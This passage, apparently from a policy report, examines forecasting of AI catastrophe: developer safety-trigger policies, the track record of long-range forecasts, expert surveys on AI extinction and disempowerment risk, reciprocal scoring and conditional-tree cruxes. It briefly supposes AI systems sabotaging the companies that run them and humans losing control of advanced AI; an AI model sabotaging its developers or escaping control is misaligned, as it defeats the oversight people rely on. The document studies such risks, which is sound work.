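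Another stand-in could compare the time society needs to prepare for a dangerous capability with the time downloadable models take to catch up with closed ones. Suppose that preparing takes 18 months, for instance to get every laboratory supplier to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that work starts when the first closed model has the capability. If downloadable models are about four months behind, anyone could download a comparable model 14 months before society is ready. If they are two years behind, society would be ready six months before they catch up. The capability reading is the same in both cases, so a useful trigger would have to take account of the lag.

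### Whether anyone acts

Developers have acted on some triggers, even early. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. These steps involved tighter security and filters, which are far less burdensome than stopping. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, partly because it argued that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace. OpenAI's framework likewise allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

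That record is short, but it suggests that commitments are unreliable when the company that must pay for an expensive action can also change the threshold that triggers it.

The Thames plan hasn't faced its most expensive test either. London built the existing barrier in response to the flood of 1953, but construction didn't begin until 1974. The agency maintains only 39% of the estuary's walls and embankments by length. A Victorian law lets it repair neglected defences in London and charge the owners, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners maintain theirs. Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether the upstream work is feasible, given how many landowners it involves, and says nobody has worked out how to pay the £20 billion. The plan's advisory group has asked the government for long-term funding and for legal force in planning decisions, according to UK Climate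 Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*.

Congress could remove some of the delay by doing the slow work before the trigger. It could create a regulator now, let it hire and train staff, and have its power to block a model take effect when independent testers report a reading agreed in advance. The 18 months would then run before the warning instead of after it. Congress could still repeal the law when the reading arrived, but that would take a public vote, whereas a company can revise its own framework without one.

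## How accurate past long-range forecasts have been

The Thames planners only need to forecast the 30 years a new barrier might take to build. A position forecaster has to look at least that far ahead. We can test whether anyone can do this by grading old forecasts whose dates have passed. Published scores range from 3% to 100% correct, and much of that spread depends on who chose the forecasts and who graded them.

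### Why most old forecasts are hard to grade

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn very little from them. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes such forecasts about its own grants.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the best sources had no figures for exactly that year.

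Hardly any past long-range forecasts came with a probability, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. When half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a terrible one if they gave each a 90% chance. Verbal descriptions of likelihood are too vague to replace numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

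Graders also need a baseline, because anyone can get a perfect score by predicting only the obvious. They could compare a forecast with a poll of educated people at the time, or with a straight line drawn through past data, but studies of long-range forecasts rarely include either. Forecasters in the best-known exercises also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved ever checked the results. When one method beat another, researchers usually couldn't tell why, because they had not assigned methods to forecasters at random.

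Open Philanthropy funded a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but the study had a further problem because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

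### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported a simpler attempt in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to assess people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb searched about a third of it, kept predictions that involved technology, and rated each for difficulty. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead, and the percentages leave out ambiguous cases.

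| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Some long-range forecasts have been impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

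Karnofsky's way of choosing the writers guards fairly well against the risk that we remember only the forecasters who got lucky. The grading leaves more room for doubt. Asimov's 44% becomes 35% if we count the ambiguous predictions as wrong and 56% if we count them as right. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The graders also had to guess how surprising a prediction had been at the time, which is hard to do once you know what happened next. Karnofsky accepts that there is no benchmark for a good score and invites readers to judge the predictions for themselves.

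Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion by grading people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Only three had made enough clear predictions to score. Michio Kaku got 3% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil had claimed 86% accuracy, and Luu's 7% comes from a list of predictions that an article cited in support of that claim. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of Kurzweil that fall in between. In one, about as many of his 1999 predictions about 2009 were true as false, and in the other, almost three times as many of his predictions about 2019 were false as true. The assessments cover partly different sets of predictions, but a range from 7% to 86% for one man suggests that a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing who did the grading.

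Luu also scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%. Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions by betting against people who had made rash ones. His score shows good judgement about which bets to take, but not an ability to foresee anything unusual.

### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, rated the accuracy of 81 statements about ground warfare in or around 2020 "quite high". The statements came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments in all.

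A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a tested prototype existed, someone was selling the system, or any country was using it even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit, and most of those who judged the statement that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors gave it 0.5. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable.

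These rules are lenient about timing. If someone in 1996 had forecast a robot scout for 2020 and it appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true. In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti describe, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. The robot scout would have had to appear between about 2013 and 2027, so the same forecast would fail. Under that rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

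Some of Kott and Perconti's choices made the test harder. They treated hedged statements, such as that a technology might arrive if research went well, as firm predictions that it would. They also published two years before the deadline, when some technologies could still have arrived in time. But they dropped statements that were too vague to assess, and some of the forecasts came from a US Army project on future warfare, which the Army could help come true by paying for the weapons they described. The study is decent evidence that well-informed people can list technologies that will exist in 25 years, but much weaker evidence that they can predict when those technologies will arrive.

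### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by collecting probabilities in advance. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered which countries would openly declare nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change.

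Tetlock and colleagues scored long-range forecasts by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Forecasts about borders were less accurate, scoring 0.86 even at five years, though no score fell below 0.75.

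These are very good results, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success by asking about things that change slowly. They note that it was easy to see that North Korea was a greater risk than Iceland. They also list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses.

AUC measures only ranking, so a forecaster who halved every probability would get the same score. A specialist could reliably rank North Korea above Iceland while giving both probabilities that were far too high. This limitation matters more for position forecasts, because the forecaster has only one world to assess and needs the probability itself to be about right.

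### How fast accuracy fades

In Tetlock's 2005 book, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% at longer range, usually three to five years, according to the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces. That decline is smaller than Tetlock suggested when he wrote that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

His later Good Judgment Project compared ordinary forecasters with *superforecasters*, generalists who had proved highly accurate on short-term questions. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this fits with their accuracy fading fairly slowly over longer periods, but the project has no data that could confirm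 it.

Halperin and Mazlish, in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, used surveys covering 89 countries and found that average economic forecasts were too extreme at every horizon up to ten years, and more so at longer ones. Simple statistical models may be better calibrated. Lunsford and West found that a random walk, which predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, with a margin of error that grows each year, was reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead for economic variables that tend to wander. They estimated the margin of error from long historical records, which don't exist for the world's chance of a good outcome from AI.

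In an analysis for the research group Rethink Priorities, David Rhys Bernard tried to measure directly how accuracy decays as the forecast horizon lengthens. He reused the surrogate estimates from eight of the development trials he had studied with Lee and Wang, covering horizons of 1 to 20 years. After he corrected for the estimates' average bias, their squared error grew by about 0.0009 squared standard deviations with each additional year of horizon. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are also compatible with no decay.

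Bernard then asked how much weight a forecast of a programme's effect should get if we start by expecting no effect. The true effects in the trials had a variance of 0.054, which gives

weight on a forecast t years ahead = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009t)

At 60 years, the forecast and our starting expectation each get half the weight, so if the forecast is for a benefit of 100, we should expect 50. By his calculation, the forecast's weight falls to 10% after 561 years. At the upper end of the confidence interval it falls that far in 158 years, and if the error grows faster and faster, it could take only 68. If the error's growth slows down, it could take more than 13,000 years.

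That range is too wide for the analysis to settle much about distant forecasts. The analysis also extends a 20-year record over centuries, and that record probably favours programmes with lasting effects. In their 2025 chapter *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, as summarised in *Bridging Data and Humanity*, Bernard and Eva Vivalt argue that incomplete data and small causes with disproportionate effects make forecasts decades or centuries ahead very difficult. They also worry that skill in one field may not carry over to another, which is a good reason not to apply a decay rate from deworming and cash grants to AI.

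### States that last

Some distant facts are easier to predict than nearer ones. Nobody can say who will win a particular election in 2100, but if humanity has gone extinct by then, it will almost certainly still be extinct in 3000. Tarsney (2022) builds a model on this idea in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future, and the challenge is that we may not be able to predict those effects.

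Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state that will then last. For such an attempt to matter, the worse state must also be one that would have lasted, since otherwise the improvement would soon have happened anyway. In outline, the expected benefit is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the attempt raises the probability that the world is in the better state when the far future begins, which Tarsney sets at 1,000 years from now. The term v(t) is how much better that state is at time t after that. The term r is the rate of events that would wipe out the difference, either a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation we saved or the rise of a new civilisation where ours would have died out.

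How much of the difference lasts depends heavily on r. If r is 0.0069 a year, which corresponds to a 50% risk each century, only 0.1% of the difference remains after 1,000 years. If r is 0.000135 a year, 87% remains after 1,000 years and 26% after 10,000. In the version of the model where people settle other stars, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* finds that $1 million spent on reducing existential risk does more expected good than the same amount spent on public health in poor countries if r is below roughly 0.000135.

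The model doesn't help anyone tell which state we are heading for, because p is an input. Suppose that by 2100 AI will have led to either a lasting good state or a lasting bad one, and that each has a 0.01% chance of ending each year. An optimist who gives the good state a 1/3 chance of arriving by 2100 gets about a 30% chance that it arrives by then and lasts until 3000. A pessimist who starts from 1/9 gets about 10%. The model extends both forecasts by 900 years, but the optimist's probability is still almost exactly three times the pessimist's.

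It is also hard to know which states will last. Tarsney suggests that some features of institutions or values may become very hard to change after a certain point, and that we may understand societies too poorly to identify those features beforehand. Extinction clearly would last, but it is much less clear whether an international agreement on AI would last for centuries or collapse at the first change of government.

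Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts more than a century ahead, so nobody can measure how well people forecast at that range. But if the outcome from AI will be settled within a few decades, a position forecaster needs to forecast only that far ahead. The forecasts of weapons and borders that have been scored for accuracy cover a similar span.

### Few forecasts of whether things will go well

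Nearly all the graded forecasts concern technologies, borders, economic quantities or other particular events, rather than whether AI will lead to a good outcome. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did estimate the risk of catastrophe, but their forecasts for 2100 can't be graded for decades.

The three science-fiction writers' accuracy seems to have depended on the subject. Of their predictions that were clearly right or wrong, they got 110 of 216 (51%) right about technology alone, and 61 of 173 (35%) right about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Clarke made most of the predictions of both kinds, so the gap may partly reflect his strengths. But it fits the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become technically feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting the long-term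 social consequences.

A position forecast depends on those consequences. The record gives some reason to trust a well-informed forecaster on questions similar to ones forecasters have answered well before, such as whether a kind of AI system will exist in 20 years or which countries are most likely to build it. It gives very little reason to trust the same forecaster's probability that people will use the system well.

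One of Heinlein's predictions was that humanity would not go extinct. Karnofsky guesses that many people at the time would have disagreed. Heinlein was right, but this is weak evidence of skill, because if he had been wrong, nobody would have been left to grade the prediction.

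## Asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe

Since 2022, researchers have asked several thousand people for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the median answers have ranged from 0.38% to about 50%. Much of the spread comes from differences in who answered and how the question defined a catastrophe.

### Who gave which answer

The most thorough attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, refined their forecasts in teams and wrote explanations, with prizes for good ones. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, reports forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

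*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed far more people but took much less of their time. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues answered an online questionnaire. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers attendees of a small 2026 conference on existential risk. They answered in February, and 59 let the organisers publish their responses.

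The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to the same pool of people every month or so. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, says it includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public as well as AI experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth wave, from May and June. Forecasters considered two scenarios for 2030, one in which AI has progressed slowly and is only a capable assistant, and one in which it has progressed so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

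| Who answered | Year | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Same | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Same | 2100 | 12% |
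| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Panel experts, slow AI progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, rapid AI progress | 2026 | Same | 2100 | 10% |

The safety leaders' median is five times the researchers'. The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, so their figure also covers nuclear war and pandemics. But the main reason for the gap is probably selection, since people who think AI might end civilisation are more likely to build a career around preventing it. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

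Selection can affect a general audience's answers even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range.

The researchers' 5% is not necessarily the neutral figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Also, only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted responded, although the team's checks found no sign that this changed the results much.

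### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly giving each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer to the version in the table was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. For another version, about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

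Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Each researcher saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, but the difference between the means is too large to be due to chance. The third version added a 100-year deadline to the first, which made little difference.

The researchers' capability forecasts were even more sensitive to the question's wording. They put the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people at 2047, but the date for every *occupation* at 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events.

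The forecasts also depend on the size of the catastrophe. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed over 10% of humanity by 2050, the same group gave a 1% chance if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. Superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a 70% chance, higher than the experts did, so they were worried about at least some harms from AI.

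*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. For 18 of these risks, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less, even with rapid progress. The two groups almost certainly had different kinds of catastrophe in mind.

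"Disempowerment" is just as ambiguous. One safety leader didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if it contained no humans like us. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Readers can't tell from their estimates whether they disagree about what will happen or only about the definition of disempowerment.

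Most of these questions also cover only disaster. Grace and colleagues came closer to a full position forecast by asking researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, then divide 100% between long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. Among all the researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

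### What the tournament's first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

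| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast AI was improving in general. If they count as little more than one result, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

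Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend, which can't be done for an AI catastrophe because there is no trend to extend.

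The institute had hoped to learn whether people who made more accurate short-term forecasts see more or less long-term risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. That could change in 2030, when more questions resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

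Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters still saw less risk than experts when both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Under this assumption, the median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what such an AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 experts answered and the second question defined extinction less precisely.

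### Whether the numbers can show movement

A government that doesn't trust any of these probabilities might still hope to learn something from whether they go up or down. To do that, it needs to know how a good forecaster's probability should change.

As the toy race between capabilities and safeguards showed, a consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities they might hold later. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and next year auditors will test whether AI companies can catch sabotage by their own systems. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the companies fail, and would then raise her forecast to 22%. If they pass, she must lower it to 6%:

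(0.25 × 22%) + (0.75 × 6%) = 10%

Her forecast will probably fall, but the less likely rise would be larger, so the average change is zero.

If she expected to be at 16% next year whatever the auditors found, someone could make money from her inconsistency. Today, at 10%, she should be willing to sell a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. Next year, at 16%, she should be willing to buy it back for $16, so she would be certain to lose $6.

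If changes in a forecast are predictable, the forecasters are using information badly. Suppose a panel's median went from 5% to 7%, 9% and 11%, and an outsider could reliably predict 13% for the following year. The panel would be reacting too slowly to what it already knew, and the outsider should use 13% now. But three rises in a row don't prove that the panel is slow, because it may have had three pieces of bad news. Researchers would need to check whether past changes predicted later ones across many questions.

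Repeated surveys about extinction are also harder to interpret because only survivors can answer the next one. The tournament's experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, including a 0.35% chance by 2030. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe or any other relevant news, their forecast should fall to about 11.7%. A forecast that stayed at 12% could therefore reflect slightly bad news.

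Surveys of AI researchers show how hard it is to interpret real changes in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet the median answer to the main extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. When researchers were asked to divide 100% among possible outcomes, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad one fell from 14% to 9%.

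Perhaps the researchers thought that growing attention to safety had offset faster progress. They may also have given a round number to mean little more than "unlikely but possible". Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, so the survey could easily have missed a real change in the mean of up to about four percentage points.

A change in who answers can also look like a change in opinion. If 50 safety leaders all say 25% and 50 AI researchers all say 5%, the average is 15%. If 70 safety leaders and 30 researchers answer the next year, the average rises to 19%, although nobody has become more worried. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues checked researchers from the original two and found that their opinions were very similar to everyone else's, but few comparisons over time include such a check.

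The tournament and the 2026 panel are harder to compare. Experts in both estimated the probability of AI killing over 10% of humanity by 2100. The tournament's experts said 12%, while the panel's said 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both of the panel's figures are lower, but this may not mean that experts have become more hopeful, because the two groups were recruited separately and the tournament figure comes from only 30 people.

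The panel can solve this problem by asking the same people again. It first did so in 2026, with a question about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and a changed sample can't explain those rises. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good, but the institute could repeat its catastrophe question in the same way. The results would probably be the best available series of stated probabilities.

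### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use these figures. They don't object to forecasting existential risk as an academic exercise. But they think a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster could provide one in only three ways.

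An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but forecasters have no comparable records for extinction caused by AI. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as precedents, but we can't tell from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A tested theory could also support a probability estimate. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the chance from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones. No such theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on future technology and on how people govern it.

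That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record may not be a reason to trust it, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI and ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%. If events of every likelihood were mixed together, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would score better.

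That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of the imagined events aren't rare. Suppose instead that both forecasters predict 500 independent events, each with a one in a million chance. The second forecaster would expect about five of them to happen. If none did, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by about 150 to 1. The argument about precedents is much harder to answer, since a perfect record on 500 rare floods and dam failures wouldn't show that someone understood AI.

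Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. They would prefer forecasts of clearer, nearer-term events, such as AI's effects on jobs.

### Choosing without a good estimate

A government still has to decide what to do, and its decision will imply something about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a safety measure would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The measure pays for itself if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the probability were lower than that, whether or not it has published an estimate.

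The calculation also shows when disagreement matters. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and its experts gave 12%, so both groups should support the measure. If it cost $500 billion, the break-even probability would be 5% and the two groups would disagree about whether to support it. But the government would also have to know that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, which may be as hard to estimate as the probability of a catastrophe.

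Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible, but it rules out any expensive measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they criticise.

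One compromise is to publish how much evidence supports a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests dividing 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For example, suppose a six-sided die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would put it at one in three.

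In the same way, an expert who says 25% might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. Another might be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and 99.6% ignorant. Both have three times as much evidence for safety as for catastrophe, so both might say 25%, but the second expert should be much easier to persuade. A series of forecasts that included the share of ignorance could therefore show whether the experts were learning, even if the probability stayed the same.

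### Scoring forecasters on each other

The tournament's organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will say, to reward good forecasts about 2050 and 2100 without waiting for the results. In the basic version, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score both teams as soon as the answers are in. In the tournament, people gave their own forecasts for years after 2030 and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts.

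If the teams can't talk to each other, they need an obvious answer that both would choose. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, this is the most accurate answer. Each team can then best predict the other's answer by studying the question carefully. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded for correct answers, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

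But the score doesn't depend on the true risk. Suppose a forecaster finds evidence that convinces her the risk is 8%, but she expects the other team's median to be 2%. If the penalty is the square of the error in percentage points, she expects to lose 36 points by answering 8% and none by answering 2%. She can use her evidence without expecting to lose points only if she thinks the other team will find it too. The method therefore discourages forecasters from using information that only they have, which might be their most valuable.

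Two teams could also get perfect scores by agreeing on any number in advance. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that organisers need rules to prevent collusion and lazy guessing. They call the method a "silver standard" that should earn trust by predicting things that can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians make collusion unnecessary. If everyone in a new tournament knows that superforecasters said 0.38% last time, the safest prediction is close to 0.38%. Answers could then become more alike over the years without anyone learning more about AI.

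The tournament's best reciprocal scorers gave lower estimates of AI extinction risk than their groups as a whole. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. Someone who trusted the scores would conclude that the risk is very low.

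There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Second, on the questions that have since resolved, the more accurate forecasters were no less worried than the others.

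*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists and superforecasters had not changed each other's views much after four months of discussion, even though they had predicted each other's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a concerned group and a sceptical group to look for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

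## Finding near-term events that would change long-run forecasts

Nobody will know for decades whether today's forecasts for 2100 were right, but forecasters can say which events in the next few years would change them. Researchers call these events *cruxes*. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, searched for cruxes about AI risk. In one, interviewers helped experts turn their worries into forecasting questions. In the other, people who disagreed about the danger spent two months trying to work out why they disagreed.

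### Building a tree from an interview

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes hour-long interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as in the tournament. The interviewer then asked for events by about 2030 that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee picked the best one and gave the probability of extinction if it happened. They then looked for a later event, usually by 2050, that would raise the risk further, and often for another by 2070.

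The answers form a *conditional tree*, which branches on whether each event happens. Every path ends in a probability of extinction. The events must be evidence about how likely extinction is, but they don't have to cause it.

Most interviewees' ideas were too vague to resolve, so a team at the institute rewrote them. One expert suggested advanced AI that can plan and is aware of its strategic position, a category the philosopher Carlsmith defined. The team's version resolves as true if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists. That is easy to check, but it measures only his opinion about whether the system exists.

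The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and colleagues who knew the worried experts' views guessed which questions those experts would find most informative. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes per question on a shorter list. In total, they rated 13 interview questions and ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Seven or eight people answered each question.

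### How much an answer is worth

A forecaster could simply pick the event that would change her forecast the most, but if that event is almost impossible, watching for it will probably teach her nothing. *Value of information* also takes account of how likely the event is. Write U for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and c for the crux. McCaslin and colleagues calculate:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

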